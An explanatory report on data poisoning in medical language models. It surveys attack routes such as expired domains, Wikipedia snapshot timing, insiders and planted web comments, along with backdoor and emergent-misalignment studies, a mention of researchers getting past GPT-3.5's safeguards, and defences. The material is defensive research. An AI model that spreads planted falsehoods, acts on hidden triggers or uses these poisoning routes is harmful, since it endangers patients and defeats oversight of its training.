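# Open medical training data and the risk of data poisoning

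## How training data can be corrupted, and the argument for data that can be inspected

Medical language models answer questions about health, summarise patients' notes and suggest diagnoses or treatments. They learn medical knowledge from a training corpus, a collection of text or records that people have usually checked only a small part of. Someone can therefore plant false material in it. Deliberately adding or altering training data to make a model misbehave is called data poisoning.

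One proposed remedy is to train such models on data that outsiders can inspect, an approach also suggested for models that answer legal questions. How much this would help depends on how developers build a model and who can access the data at each step.

### Building a medical language model

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, usually uses text from the web. A training program splits the text into tokens, each a word or part of one, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. The program then adjusts the model's parameters (or weights), the numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token more likely. This procedure doesn't distinguish true sentences from false ones. If the corpus contains a sentence calling a drug safe in pregnancy, the model becomes slightly more likely to produce that sentence, regardless of who wrote it or why.

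Developers train large language models on enormous quantities of text. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites an estimate of 11 trillion tokens for a model with 520 billion parameters in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* reports that developers also used biomedical articles and hospital records stripped of names to train the earlier medical models BioBERT and GatorTron.

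Anyone who can publish a web page can try to get text into such a corpus, but there are more reliable methods. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the NSA, CISA, FBI and partner agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand, describes two. The first exploits datasets published as lists of web addresses rather than copies of the pages. Some of those addresses are on expired domains, and an attacker who buys the domains controls what people later download from them. The agencies estimate that buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively costs about $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for one dataset, COYO-700M. The second method exploits Wikipedia, which publishes snapshots of its text twice a month at known times. A false edit made just before a snapshot stays in the download even if a volunteer soon reverts it. According to an analysis the agencies cite, an attacker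 could poison up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the model on a smaller set of examples to adapt it to a task or field. For medicine, these might be exam questions with worked answers, or pairs of answers that clinicians have ranked. The people who write, label or rank the examples can alter them. Sometimes an AI model produces the answers, as in *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), and whoever supplies such a model also influences the data.

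When a hospital adapts a model with its own records, many more people can tamper with the training data. In *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures*, Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues (2026) list radiology technicians, pathology and records staff, data analysts and research coordinators, all of whom could insert false data while doing their ordinary jobs. An insider at a vendor could corrupt the base model for every hospital that buys it. The researchers also describe an attack by people who don't work at the hospital. Over 12 to 18 months, 200 to 500 recruits would book real appointments and tell doctors scripted histories, which note-taking software would enter into the records used to train the next model. The researchers estimate that this would cost $20,000 to $200,000. All of their scenarios are hypothetical, and they rate their confidence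 in this one as low because it has no precedent.

The finished model may also use retrieval, where the system fetches documents when a user asks a question and gives them to the model to use in its answer. Anyone who can edit those documents can change the answer without altering the training data. NIST therefore lists control of these documents and control of training data as separate capabilities.

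*Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) measured the effect of poisoning on several models that interpret medical images. On one set of true-or-false questions about chest X-rays, the older model GPT-4o was right 67% of the time without retrieved material and about 90% of the time with clean retrieved material. With poisoned material it scored between 78% and 86%, depending on the attack and the search software. A hospital that compared the poisoned system only with the model without retrieval would therefore have recorded an improvement.

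### Poisoning, honest error and unknown origin

Accidental errors can look much like poisoning. The security agencies note that data from a third party may contain inaccurate information "either unintentionally or through malicious intent", and it is often impossible to tell which from the text alone. A guideline with a mistyped dose and a planted page with a forged one may contain the same sentence. But someone who forges a dose can repeat it across many pages and word it to get past filters, a pattern that typing errors don't usually produce.

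A false answer does not prove that anyone tampered with the data, because models also hallucinate, meaning they produce confident statements with no basis in fact. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) classes hallucination as mainly a reliability problem, with no active attacker behind it.

Data of unknown origin lacks provenance, the record of where it came from, who collected it, when and how, and what anyone has done to it since. Such data may be accurate, but nobody can find out whether it is. Poisoned data, by contrast, may have excellent provenance. If a technician enters a false reading under her own login, the record of where the reading came from is still complete and true. The security agencies make a similar point about signed metadata, which can help show whether a file is authentic but cannot by itself show whether its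 content is true.

Poisoning takes two main forms, which differ in who sees the damage. False-fact poisoning makes a model state a falsehood to anyone who asks, so a single well-chosen question would expose it. Suppose an attacker fills the web with pages claiming that a drug known to cause birth defects is harmless in pregnancy, and a model trained on those pages repeats the claim to every pregnant woman who asks about the drug. Researchers have planted medical falsehoods in a corpus this way, in an experiment that NYU Langone describes.

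Trigger poisoning, also called a backdoor, makes a model misbehave only when a chosen phrase or pattern appears. In one of Abtahi and colleagues' scenarios, an insider slips 100 to 200 biased ratings into the few thousand examples a hospital uses to adapt its model. The model then recommends a particular medicine whenever a patient's description contains a subtle cue, and behaves normally otherwise. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes early triggers such as the meaningless string "cf", and later attacks in which the trigger is a type of sentence structure, so an inspector has no specific word to search for.

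### Open, curated, audited

Developers differ in how much of their models they publish. The developer of a proprietary model, such as Google's Med-PaLM, keeps both the parameters and the training data private. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the parameters, but the developer has not published the training data. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues place most medical language models in one of these two groups, and they count Google's MedGemma as open-weight. Fully open models, such as the general-purpose models OLMo and Apertus, come with their parameters, training data and training code.

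The phrase "open source" is a poor guide to whether an AI model's training data can be inspected. The Open Source Initiative, which is behind the best-known definition of open-source software, marks the training data of an open source AI model as "released", but a footnote limits this to cases where release is legally allowed. Schneier (2024), in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of "Open Source AI"*, objected that the definition permits secret training data, although the data is in effect a neural network's source code. The footnote matters a good deal in medicine, where a developer may have no right to publish patient records.

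A curated dataset is one whose items somebody selected and checked against stated rules. An audit is an examination of data or a model against stated criteria, with the results reported. A dataset can be open, curated or audited without being the other two. Anyone can download a raw crawl of the web that nobody has curated. A hospital may carefully curate a collection of scans and never release it. Auditors could still examine those scans through controlled access, which lets approved people use data under conditions, often inside a secure computing environment, without the data being published. The word "curated" is sometimes used loosely. The security agencies apply it to LAION-2B, a web-scale collection, in the same passage that explains how to poison it by buying expired domains.

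A good record of training data makes an audit easier but does not replace it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes that developers log the sources, collection method, licences and restrictions, and filtering of each part of a corpus, along with the version that entered training. Such a log could be complete and accurate even if the corpus were full of errors.

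### The argument, premise by premise

The case for inspectable data has five premises:

1. A model's behaviour depends on its training data, so whoever alters the data can alter the behaviour.
2. Ordinary tests of the finished model can miss the alteration.
3. Someone therefore has to check the data.
4. Outsiders can check only what they can see.
5. Regulated fields such as medicine and law require checks by outsiders.

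If all of this holds, models for those fields should learn from data that outsiders can inspect.

A model's behaviour depends on more than its training data. *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* reports an experiment in which researchers inserted false biomedical facts into a model by directly editing 1.1% of its weights, leaving the training data unchanged. They tested the method on 1,025 such facts, and the model's performance on other biomedical tasks held up. Inspecting the training data would not reveal this kind of tampering.

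NIST observes that crude poisoning, which degrades a model across the board, usually shows up in standard measures such as accuracy. Targeted and trigger poisoning affect only a small set of inputs, so a test without those inputs cannot detect the damage. Attackers aim for normal performance on clean inputs, which Fendley and colleagues list among the standard measures of how good an attack is.

Developers can also defend against poisoned data without inspecting the corpus. *Data Poisoning a Threat to Medical LLMs*, a trade report, recommends comparing a model's answers with a knowledge graph, a database of facts stored as linked pairs, such as a drug and the disease it treats. NIST suggests designing software so that a corrupted model can do little harm. The argument so far therefore supports checking the data as one defence among several, which is a weaker conclusion than advocates of open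 data sometimes want.

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues write that without both the training data and the training pipeline, "a comprehensive audit is impossible". That seems right, but an auditor can also see the data through controlled access. The claim therefore supports independent inspection, but is not enough on its own to justify publishing the data.

The premise about regulated fields partly describes how things ought to be, since Abtahi and colleagues find that regulators and clinical validation procedures rarely require tests against deliberate attacks.

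### Where inspection can fail

A published pretraining corpus can be too large for people to read in full. At 250 words a minute and three-quarters of a word per token, one person reading without a break would need about 60,000 years to get through 11 trillion tokens. Inspecting a pretraining corpus therefore means running software filters over it and reading samples. Fine-tuning sets are small enough for people to read a useful share, if somebody pays clinicians to do it.

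People who inspect the data may still miss the poisoning. In another of Abtahi and colleagues' hypothetical cases, an insider adds 250 poisoned images to a million. An inspector who drew 1,000 images at random would have roughly a 78% chance of drawing none of the 250, and might not recognise a poisoned image if she drew one. Fendley and colleagues describe "clean label" attacks, in which every altered item carries a label that a human reviewer would judge correct. The security agencies likewise warn of edits that look valid to human reviewers but change what a model learns. The published corpus may also differ slightly from the one the developer used. *OPEN-1B* (2026) notes that publishing data and code does not guarantee the exact training process, because training runs normally cannot be repeated to the last digit. Its developers built a run whose steps an outsider can recompute and compare.

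Attackers can also read published data. The expired-domain and Wikipedia attacks work because the list of web addresses and the snapshot schedule are public. Maupin, Spick and Geifman (2025), in *Safeguarding Open Science from exploitative practices*, argue more generally that open data guards against research misconduct but can also be exploited. Still, keeping data secret gives limited protection, since an attacker can guess that a language model was trained on Wikipedia. Publication also helps defenders. If a curator publishes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short code that changes if the file does, anyone who downloads the file can detect whether it has been altered.

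The most serious objection to opening medical data is the risk to patients' privacy. According to 科技日报's *《自然》发文提示：用个人数据训练医疗AI有泄露隐私的风险* (2026), a Chinese newspaper's account of a study in *Nature*, researchers at the Technical University of Munich tested whether an attacker could tell if a particular person's data had been used to train a model. They used seven large clinical datasets of images, heart traces and health records. The attacks almost always succeeded against the individuals they targeted. People with rare diseases, ethnic minorities and poorer patients were more exposed than others, and larger models leaked more information. The researchers called for strict access control. Keeping the records private does not prevent these attacks, because they work on the trained model, but publishing the records would expose patients far more directly. However, Abtahi and colleagues argue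 that American and European privacy law makes coordinated attacks harder to notice, because it discourages hospitals from comparing records across patients.

Which of these failures matters varies from one experiment or incident to the next. Four questions bring it out in each case:

1. Who could alter the data?
2. Would inspection of the data have shown the fault?
3. Did ordinary tests of the model show it?
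4. What would have prevented the harm?

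## Experiments that poisoned medical training data

*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment of this kind. The team, at New York University, planted false medical articles in a training corpus, trained language models on it and compared them with models trained on the clean version. This was false-fact poisoning without a trigger.

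### False vaccine articles in The Pile

The corpus was The Pile, a popular public collection of 22 datasets. It includes biomedical papers and abstracts from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's index, alongside court opinions, computer code, film subtitles and raw web pages. In the paper's supplement, the researchers sort the 22 datasets by whether anyone, such as a peer reviewer or an editor, checks the text rigorously. They class seven as vulnerable, including Common Crawl's web pages. PubMed supplies most of the mentions of medical concepts. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* (Artsi, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 27.4% come from unmoderated web sources. The exposure may be somewhat greater, since the researchers class Wikipedia as stable even though a well-timed edit can get into its snapshots.

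The researchers used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to write the false articles, and easily got around its safeguards. Fifty thousand articles averaging 600 tokens cost less than $100. The articles read like genuine research but gave advice contrary to accepted practice. NYU Langone mentions one about the safety of opening a patient's skull without anaesthesia.

The team then trained its own models from scratch. The first seven had 1.3 billion parameters each. One was clean, and the other six drew 0.5% or 1% of their training text from the false articles. The team also tried much smaller proportions of false text in 4-billion-parameter models trained on about 105 billion tokens. The supplement describes only models that the team trained itself, so NYU Langone's statement that the team injected misinformation into GPT-4 and LLaMA 2 appears to be a mistake.

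In the experiment that made the news, the team replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8 percent, according to the paper as quoted in Tangermann's *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI’s Training Data Is Misinformation*. This took 2,000 articles, or about 1,500 pages, and cost $5. The figures are consistent. One million is 0.001 percent of 100 billion, and 2,000 articles of 600 tokens each make 1.2 million tokens, which would cost about $4 at the price of the larger batch.

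To measure harm, the researchers gave each model the opening words of a sentence about some aspect of a medical concept, such as its symptoms or treatment, and let the model continue. People then read hundreds of these passages. Tian and Rizoiu describe this in *Misinformation Without Triggers* (2026) as blinded clinical review, meaning the reviewers did not know which model had produced a passage.

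It is unclear whether 4.8% is a relative increase or a rise in percentage points. If a clean model produced harmful text in 20% of passages, a relative increase would take that to 21%, and a rise in percentage points would take it to about 25%. Artsi and colleagues repeat the figure without specifying which is meant. So does Carew, a physician who reviewed the study, but he also gives its p-value, 0.038. This means that if poisoning had no effect, a difference this large would turn up by chance about 4% of the time. The p-value favours percentage points, because in a standard test for comparing two proportions, a difference between 20% and 21% needs more than 10,000 passages per model to reach it, while a difference between 20% and 25% needs only several hundred. But the 20% is an assumption, and if most of the clean model's passages were already harmful, the figure could also be a relative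 increase.

On either reading, the effect is modest and the evidence for it is fairly weak. Researchers conventionally accept p-values below 0.05, so this one passes narrowly. The team also describes 0.001% as the smallest dose at which it found a significant effect, and a result selected that way is more likely to be partly due to luck than one from a single planned comparison. Carew adds that the study used only one dataset. Tangermann's headline claim that "the Whole Thing Becomes Compromised" goes well beyond this evidence.

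The poisoned models matched the clean ones on five standard sets of medical questions, including one from medical licensing exams, and on two standard tests of general language ability. One likely reason is that few exam questions concern the poisoned subjects. Another may be that the models were small and had little training, so they probably scored not far above guessing on medical exams, which left little room for poisoning to lower their scores. The unchanged scores alone are therefore limited evidence that standard tests miss poisoning, but later experiments with more capable models support the same conclusion.

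An inspector reading random samples of the corpus would probably have missed the fake articles. One token in 100,000 was false, so reading 10,000 random passages would have given about a 10% chance of finding a false one. Searching for text about vaccines would have improved the odds, but the inspector would still have needed the expertise to recognise a fake paper. NYU Langone describes how an attacker could also hide articles on a web page as invisible text. Anyone with access to the corpus could read this text, even though visitors to the page could not see it.

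The team tried three common remedies on poisoned models, and none significantly reduced the harmful output. They instructed one model to keep to evidence-based medicine, supplied it with PubMed abstracts through retrieval, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions with answers. However, the models had not been trained to follow instructions, and the researchers acknowledge that the remedies might work better on models that had.

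### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

The defence that Alber and colleagues propose works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads an answer and extracts each medical claim as a triplet, meaning a subject, a relationship and an object, such as "aspirin, may treat, headache".
2. A smaller language model turns these terms into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and the program uses them to find the closest concepts and relationship in a knowledge graph. "Lung cancer" can thus find "lung carcinoma".
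3. The program looks up whether the graph contains the resulting triplet. If the claim contains a negation, it reverses the verdict, so "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" passes because the graph has no link from aspirin to that treatment.
4. The program flags passages with claims that do not match.

The graph was BIOS, which software had compiled from PubMed. The version used here held 21,706 concepts and 416,302 triplets.

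The method caught 91.9% of harmful passages, with an F1 score of 85.7%. The first figure is the recall, the share of harmful passages that the method flags. Precision is the share of flagged passages that really are harmful. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Solving for precision gives:

precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.857 × 0.919 / (1.838 − 0.857) ≈ 0.803

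About 80.3% of the flagged passages were harmful, and the rest were false alarms. The supplement gives the same figure. Artsi and colleagues report 81.3%, which would make the F1 score 86.3%. They may have used the recall for single claims by mistake, which is 81.3%.

The method's precision of 80% was high partly because harmful passages were common in the test. About 71% of the test passages were harmful, and the method flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. These shares can be worked out using the method's accuracy, the share of all passages it judged correctly, which was 78.1%. For every 100 harmful passages, the method missed 8.1 and raised 22.5 false alarms, a total of 30.6 errors. Errors made up 21.9% of all passages, so there were about 40 harmless passages for every 100 harmful ones.

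A system that doctors or patients actually use should give harmful answers far less often. With the same recall and the same rate of false alarms, screening 10,000 answers would go like this:

| Harmful answers in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,150 (as in the test) | 6,570 | 1,600 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 920 | 5,100 | 15% |
| 100 | 92 | 5,600 | 2% |

In the last row, a clinician who reviewed the flagged answers would find about one harmful answer in every 60. A better model might produce fewer false alarms, since the small models in the test may have written vague or odd sentences that match nothing in the graph. But even if the method flagged only 5% of harmless answers, the last row would still have about 500 false alarms, compared with 92 harmful answers caught.

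The program also flags true new medical findings until somebody adds them to the graph, because it treats any claim missing from the graph as false. If an answer concerns a new drug, the search for the closest concept may return an older drug, and the program would then check the claim against the older drug's entries.

*Assessing Automated Fact-Checking for Medical LLM Responses with Knowledge Graphs* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes FAITH, a system that marks a claim as unverifiable if it can't find the claim's terms in its graph, and leaves that claim out of the score. This avoids lowering the score for a true claim about a new drug, but it also leaves false claims with unknown terms unchecked.

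FAITH also follows chains of links instead of requiring a direct one, so different graphs suit it. Zhou and colleagues used the Unified Medical Language System, which has more than 23 million relationships. Alber's team had tested an earlier version and found it much worse than BIOS for their purpose, because it mostly links synonyms. They found no route from appendicitis to its treatment, appendectomy.

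Zhou and colleagues had 20 British clinicians grade answers, and FAITH's scores matched the clinicians' grades better than other automatic methods did (a correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). FAITH was less good at finding the specific error. When the clinicians marked the most incorrect claim in an answer, FAITH identified the same claims with an F1 score of only 0.62, though the marked claim was among its five lowest-scoring claims 83.6% of the time. That is good enough to direct a reviewer's attention, but not to block answers automatically. Adding 20% random false links to the graph made FAITH's checks worse, so the graph needs protection as well.

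### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

In fine-tuning, an attacker may control a large share of the examples. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024) reports an early test in which researchers at the Mayo Clinic altered the fine-tuning examples for BioGPT, a small medical model, so that its answers about breast cancer would mention drugs of their choosing. The poisoned model mentioned those drugs much more often than the clean model, yet the two scored almost the same on automatic measures of fluency.

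A larger study tested the kind of model that hospitals might adapt. In *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) used 1,000 discharge notes from an American hospital's critical care units for training and another 200 for testing. They prepared a normal and a harmful answer to each note for three tasks. For disease prevention, the harmful answer advised against a COVID-19 vaccine. For treatment, it added ibuprofen and warfarin, which together raise the risk of bleeding. For diagnosis, it recommended unnecessary scans.

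The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and six openly available models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The following table gives the share of test patients for whom two of the newest models made each recommendation after fine-tuning on only normal or only harmful answers.

| Recommendation | GPT-4o, normal | GPT-4o, poisoned | Llama 3.3 70B, normal | Llama 3.3 70B, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
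| COVID-19 vaccine | 99.5% | 20.4% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Dangerous drug combination | 0.5% | 60.2% | 5.5% | 94.5% |
| MRI scan | 45.5% | 97.0% | 46.8% | 98.0% |

These effects are much larger than those Alber and colleagues found, but they required a much larger share of poisoned data. When Yang and colleagues mixed harmful and normal answers, harmful advice became more common as the harmful share grew, and for some scans it levelled off only when that share reached around 75%. The study shows what someone who controls most of the fine-tuning data can do, such as a person who fine-tunes a model and passes it on to others. It is weak evidence about what an insider could do by slipping in a handful of examples.

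A hospital that received such a model could easily miss the tampering, because a low rate of vaccine recommendations would not reveal it by itself. Even before any fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine for 100% of patients, while the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 recommended it for 8%.

Ordinary exams didn't clearly reveal the poisoning either. Yang and colleagues compared poisoned and clean versions of GPT-4o on three sets of medical questions for each of the three tasks. The poisoned model did slightly better in three of the nine comparisons. The largest drop was 6.5 percentage points, from 67.7% to 61.2%. Chance doesn't easily explain that drop or another of 3.7 points. So poisoning did affect some scores, but only someone who had a clean version of the model for comparison could have noticed.

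Anyone who read the 1,000 fine-tuning examples would probably have noticed the poisoning, because the same pair of drugs appeared in answer after answer. But a hospital that downloads only a model's parameters doesn't see those examples.

### Bad medical advice and misbehaviour elsewhere

Fine-tuning on bad advice can also change a model's answers on subjects absent from the data, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) counts an answer as emergent misalignment if it is misaligned (roughly, harmful or contrary to what the model's developers intend), coherent, and outside the subject of the fine-tuning data. In the usual test, the model answers eight open-ended questions, and another model scores the answers for alignment and coherence. The subject of each answer also needs checking because some of the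 questions overlap with the training data. For example, if a model trained on risky financial advice gives a reckless answer about making money quickly, that answer does not count as emergent misalignment.

Betley and colleagues first reported emergent misalignment in GPT-4o after fine-tuning it on computer code with hidden security flaws. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) extends the finding to wrong advice in health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other fields, using 6,000 questions in each. Every set made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, to a similar degree. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong ones, and they are also harder to spot when checking the data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that such models have recommended self-harm or expressed a wish to take over the world.

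The incorrect content, rather than fine-tuning in general, seems to be responsible. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) cites experiments in which harmless versions of the same datasets caused no comparable change. One possible explanation is that a model trained on thousands of harmful answers learns to imitate the sort of character who would give them, and then does so on every subject. The paper compares this to models that learn facts from a particular century and later reason as if they were living in it.

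Researchers disagree about how readily the effect appears. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 openly available models. Developers could usually avoid it by stopping the training earlier, which kept more than 90% of what the model had learned about its task. The exception was medical advice, where the misalignment emerged early and stopping sooner could not separate it from learning the task. The paper's explanation is that reckless advice to patients is close in meaning to the questions used to test for misalignment, while insecure code is far from them.

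Diluting the bad data also reduces misalignment. *Activation Oracles* fine-tuned two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters on data that was half bad advice and half ordinary conversation. Bad medical advice caused negligible misalignment in both, and only one model trained on risky financial advice showed a significant amount, in 18% of answers. A few false answers planted among many sound ones would therefore probably not make a medical model broadly misaligned, but they might still teach it those particular falsehoods.

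Careful pretraining does not appear to protect a model against bad fine-tuning. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models pretrained on different text about AI. The differences in text changed how often the models misbehaved at first, but all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or encouragement of dangerous sports. Publishing a well-curated pretraining corpus would therefore leave an important part of the risk uncovered unless the fine-tuning data is also open to inspection.

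Medical exams and tests of truthfulness are both poor tests for this kind of damage. Fine-tuning did harm in 15 cases in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, but only 5 of them showed both misalignment and a loss of truthfulness.

### Newer and larger models

Today's leading models are far larger than those Alber and colleagues used, and developers train them further to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. None of the experiments above poisoned the pretraining of such a model. Whether size protects a model depends partly on whether an attacker needs more poisoned documents as the corpus grows, which experiments with as few as 250 documents have tested. Yang and colleagues found no sign that newer models are better at resisting poisoned fine-tuning data. Llama 3.3 was more vulnerable than the Llama 2 models, and GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4.

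Tian and Rizoiu tested the effect of false facts on eight models with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, most of them newer than those in the other poisoning studies. They trained the models further on up to 1,000 false statements per fact, for example that the capital of France is Berlin, and trained control models on the true statements instead. When asked directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital in at least 95.8% of cases on average.

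The researchers then asked each model yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained the capital, and a fixed rule used the answers to pick one of eight cities. The rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than with the control models. A model can evidently repeat a falsehood almost every time but act on it much less often, so the rate of false answers may overstate the effect on decisions.

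The false statements also changed the model's choices about some facts that still passed the direct test. In the smallest model, after 500 false statements per fact, such facts accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the choice switched from the true capital to the false one. So a correct answer to a well-chosen question doesn't guarantee that the model is unaffected.

Tian and Rizoiu also provide better evidence on exams. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on false statements about capitals or about the spleen, then gave it 14,042 questions from a broad knowledge test. It scored within about 0.3 percentage points of models trained on true statements. Both kinds of model scored 4 to 8 points below the original, so the extra training itself caused nearly all of the drop. A hospital that saw only the lower score would have had no reason to suspect false content.

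The researchers tested real misinformation by training models on Facebook posts that claimed police had arrested more than 180 people for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact, 183 people faced legal action of various kinds, and police charged 24 over deliberately lit fires. Models trained on the posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 for models trained on neutral text. Only 7 of those 15 answers gave the number 183, so a checker that searched for that number would have missed the other 8. However, the posts made up 1.76% of the training text, well over a thousand times the share in Alber and colleagues' vaccine experiment.

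Finally, Tian and Rizoiu tried to repair poisoned models by training them on the facts. When false statements had replaced the true ones, the retrained models chose the right capital in at least 96.4% of direct comparisons, but won only 10.8% of the games, slightly less than chance. Clean models given the same extra training won 88.4%. When the false statements had been added beside the true ones, the retrained models still won 82.7%. The comparison rests on a few runs of one model. Adding false statements is closer to an attack through the web, where the attacker adds false pages and the true ones stay online.

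## How many poisoned documents are needed, and how many reach a training corpus

Researchers often describe a dose of poison as a share of the training text, such as the 0.001% in the vaccine misinformation experiment, but a large experiment in 2025 found that the share hardly matters for one kind of attack. Where the share does matter, larger models should be harder to poison, because developers train them on more text and an attacker would have to write more to reach the same share.

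### A backdoor from 250 documents

For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They used about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the smallest models learned from about 12 billion tokens and the largest from about 260 billion. They also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and twice as many tokens.

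The attack was a backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data and ran every combination three times. They measured the result with perplexity, which is high when a text is improbable. When perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger, the text was visibly damaged.

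The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise exceeded 200 at every model size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's usual training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

Further experiments showed the same pattern. The team resumed training Pythia, an openly published model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on. The team also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to how well the backdoor worked.

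The gap between a fixed number of poisoned documents and a fixed share of the corpus widens quickly as models grow. The table below uses a share of 0.1%, the figure assumed in earlier work on pretraining, and documents of the same length as those Souly and colleagues used. The last row shows the result for the 11-trillion-token corpus that NIST cites.

| Training text | Documents needed at a 0.1% share | Documents needed if the number is fixed |
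|---|---|---|
| 12 billion tokens | 7,100 | 250 |
| 260 billion tokens | 155,000 | 250 |
| 11 trillion tokens | 6.5 million | 250, if the pattern holds |

One person with a language model could write 250 documents in an afternoon, whereas writing 6.5 million would be a major operation. Random sampling is also even less likely to find 250 poisoned documents in a larger corpus. If the average document has 1,000 tokens, they make up about one in a million documents in a corpus of 260 billion tokens. But a program that flags improbable text should find these particular documents easily, because most of each one is gibberish.

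The last row is an extrapolation. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The team did not test whether the backdoors survive the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor.

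### From a comment box to a training corpus

Souly and colleagues put their poisoned documents directly into the training data, whereas an outsider would first have to get such documents collected and past the developer's filters. Anthropic considers this the attacker's main difficulty, noting that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make that page longer.

The earlier attacks through expired domains and well-timed Wikipedia edits come from a 2023 paper by Carlini and colleagues. According to Souly and colleagues, the Wikipedia attack could have poisoned about 0.27% of Dolma, an open training corpus. But Wikipedia supplies only 0.067% of the documents in the newer Dolma 3, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026). A developer can also protect one well-known source fairly easily, for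 example by using an older snapshot from which volunteers have had time to remove false edits.

Graf and colleagues studied a route that is harder to close, the comment sections of ordinary websites. They estimated the chance that a comment planted on a random page ends up in a training corpus:

P(included) = P(page accepts comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page survives filtering)

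Each probability after the first applies only to what got through the previous step. The researchers estimated them as follows:

1. They scanned 181,857 pages from a late-2025 crawl by Common Crawl, the archive that supplies most web text for open corpora, and found comment sections on 3.4%.
2. On copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with planted questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then ran the program that extracts plain text for Dolma 3. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.
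3. They applied Dolma 3's filters. General rules on matters such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the pages, a language filter kept 40.4% of the remainder, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of what was left. Together that is 5.5%.

The result is:

P(included) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus, an attacker would have to try 250 / 0.00134, or roughly 190,000 pages, which automated tools can manage. Most of those pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments. Targeting only English pages would reduce the number further, because the language filter removed about 60% of the pages that reached it.

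The attack is harder than the 3.4% suggests, because that figure counts all pages with comments, whether or not a stranger can post there. In a larger count by Graf and colleagues, at most 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. An attacker limited to those would have to search about 820,000 pages. The researchers posted nothing on real websites, so the estimate also doesn't account for moderators or spam filters.

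The figure of 250 may be too low for comments, and nobody has shown that 250 short comments are enough to install a backdoor. A 37.5-word comment is about 50 tokens long, while the poisoned documents in the backdoor experiment averaged 1,680 tokens. Matching that experiment's total amount of poisoned text would take about 8,400 surviving comments, or some 6 million random pages.

The filters evaluate whole pages, so whether a planted comment survives depends mostly on the page around it. This may explain why rewording comments did not significantly increase their survival. Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite comments that made false claims, such as "raw pork is safe to eat", over several rounds, using the filter results as feedback. Publishing the filters lets attackers test their text this way in advance. Such testing gained little in this experiment, but attackers could still use published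 data to choose pages that are more likely to pass.

### Advertisements and rewriting

Poisoned text placed in advertisements seems unlikely to reach a training corpus through Common Crawl, even though anyone can pay to advertise on thousands of sites. Graf and colleagues examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. About 93% of the slots were empty placeholders, because a browser normally loads an advertisement only when someone opens the page, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run the code that loads it. When the researchers opened 10,000 pages in a full browser, most advertisements appeared, but 76% of the slots held separate frames whose contents are not included in the page's own text. About 6% contained readable text, but this was Google's automatic topic links and stray program code, none of it written by advertisers.

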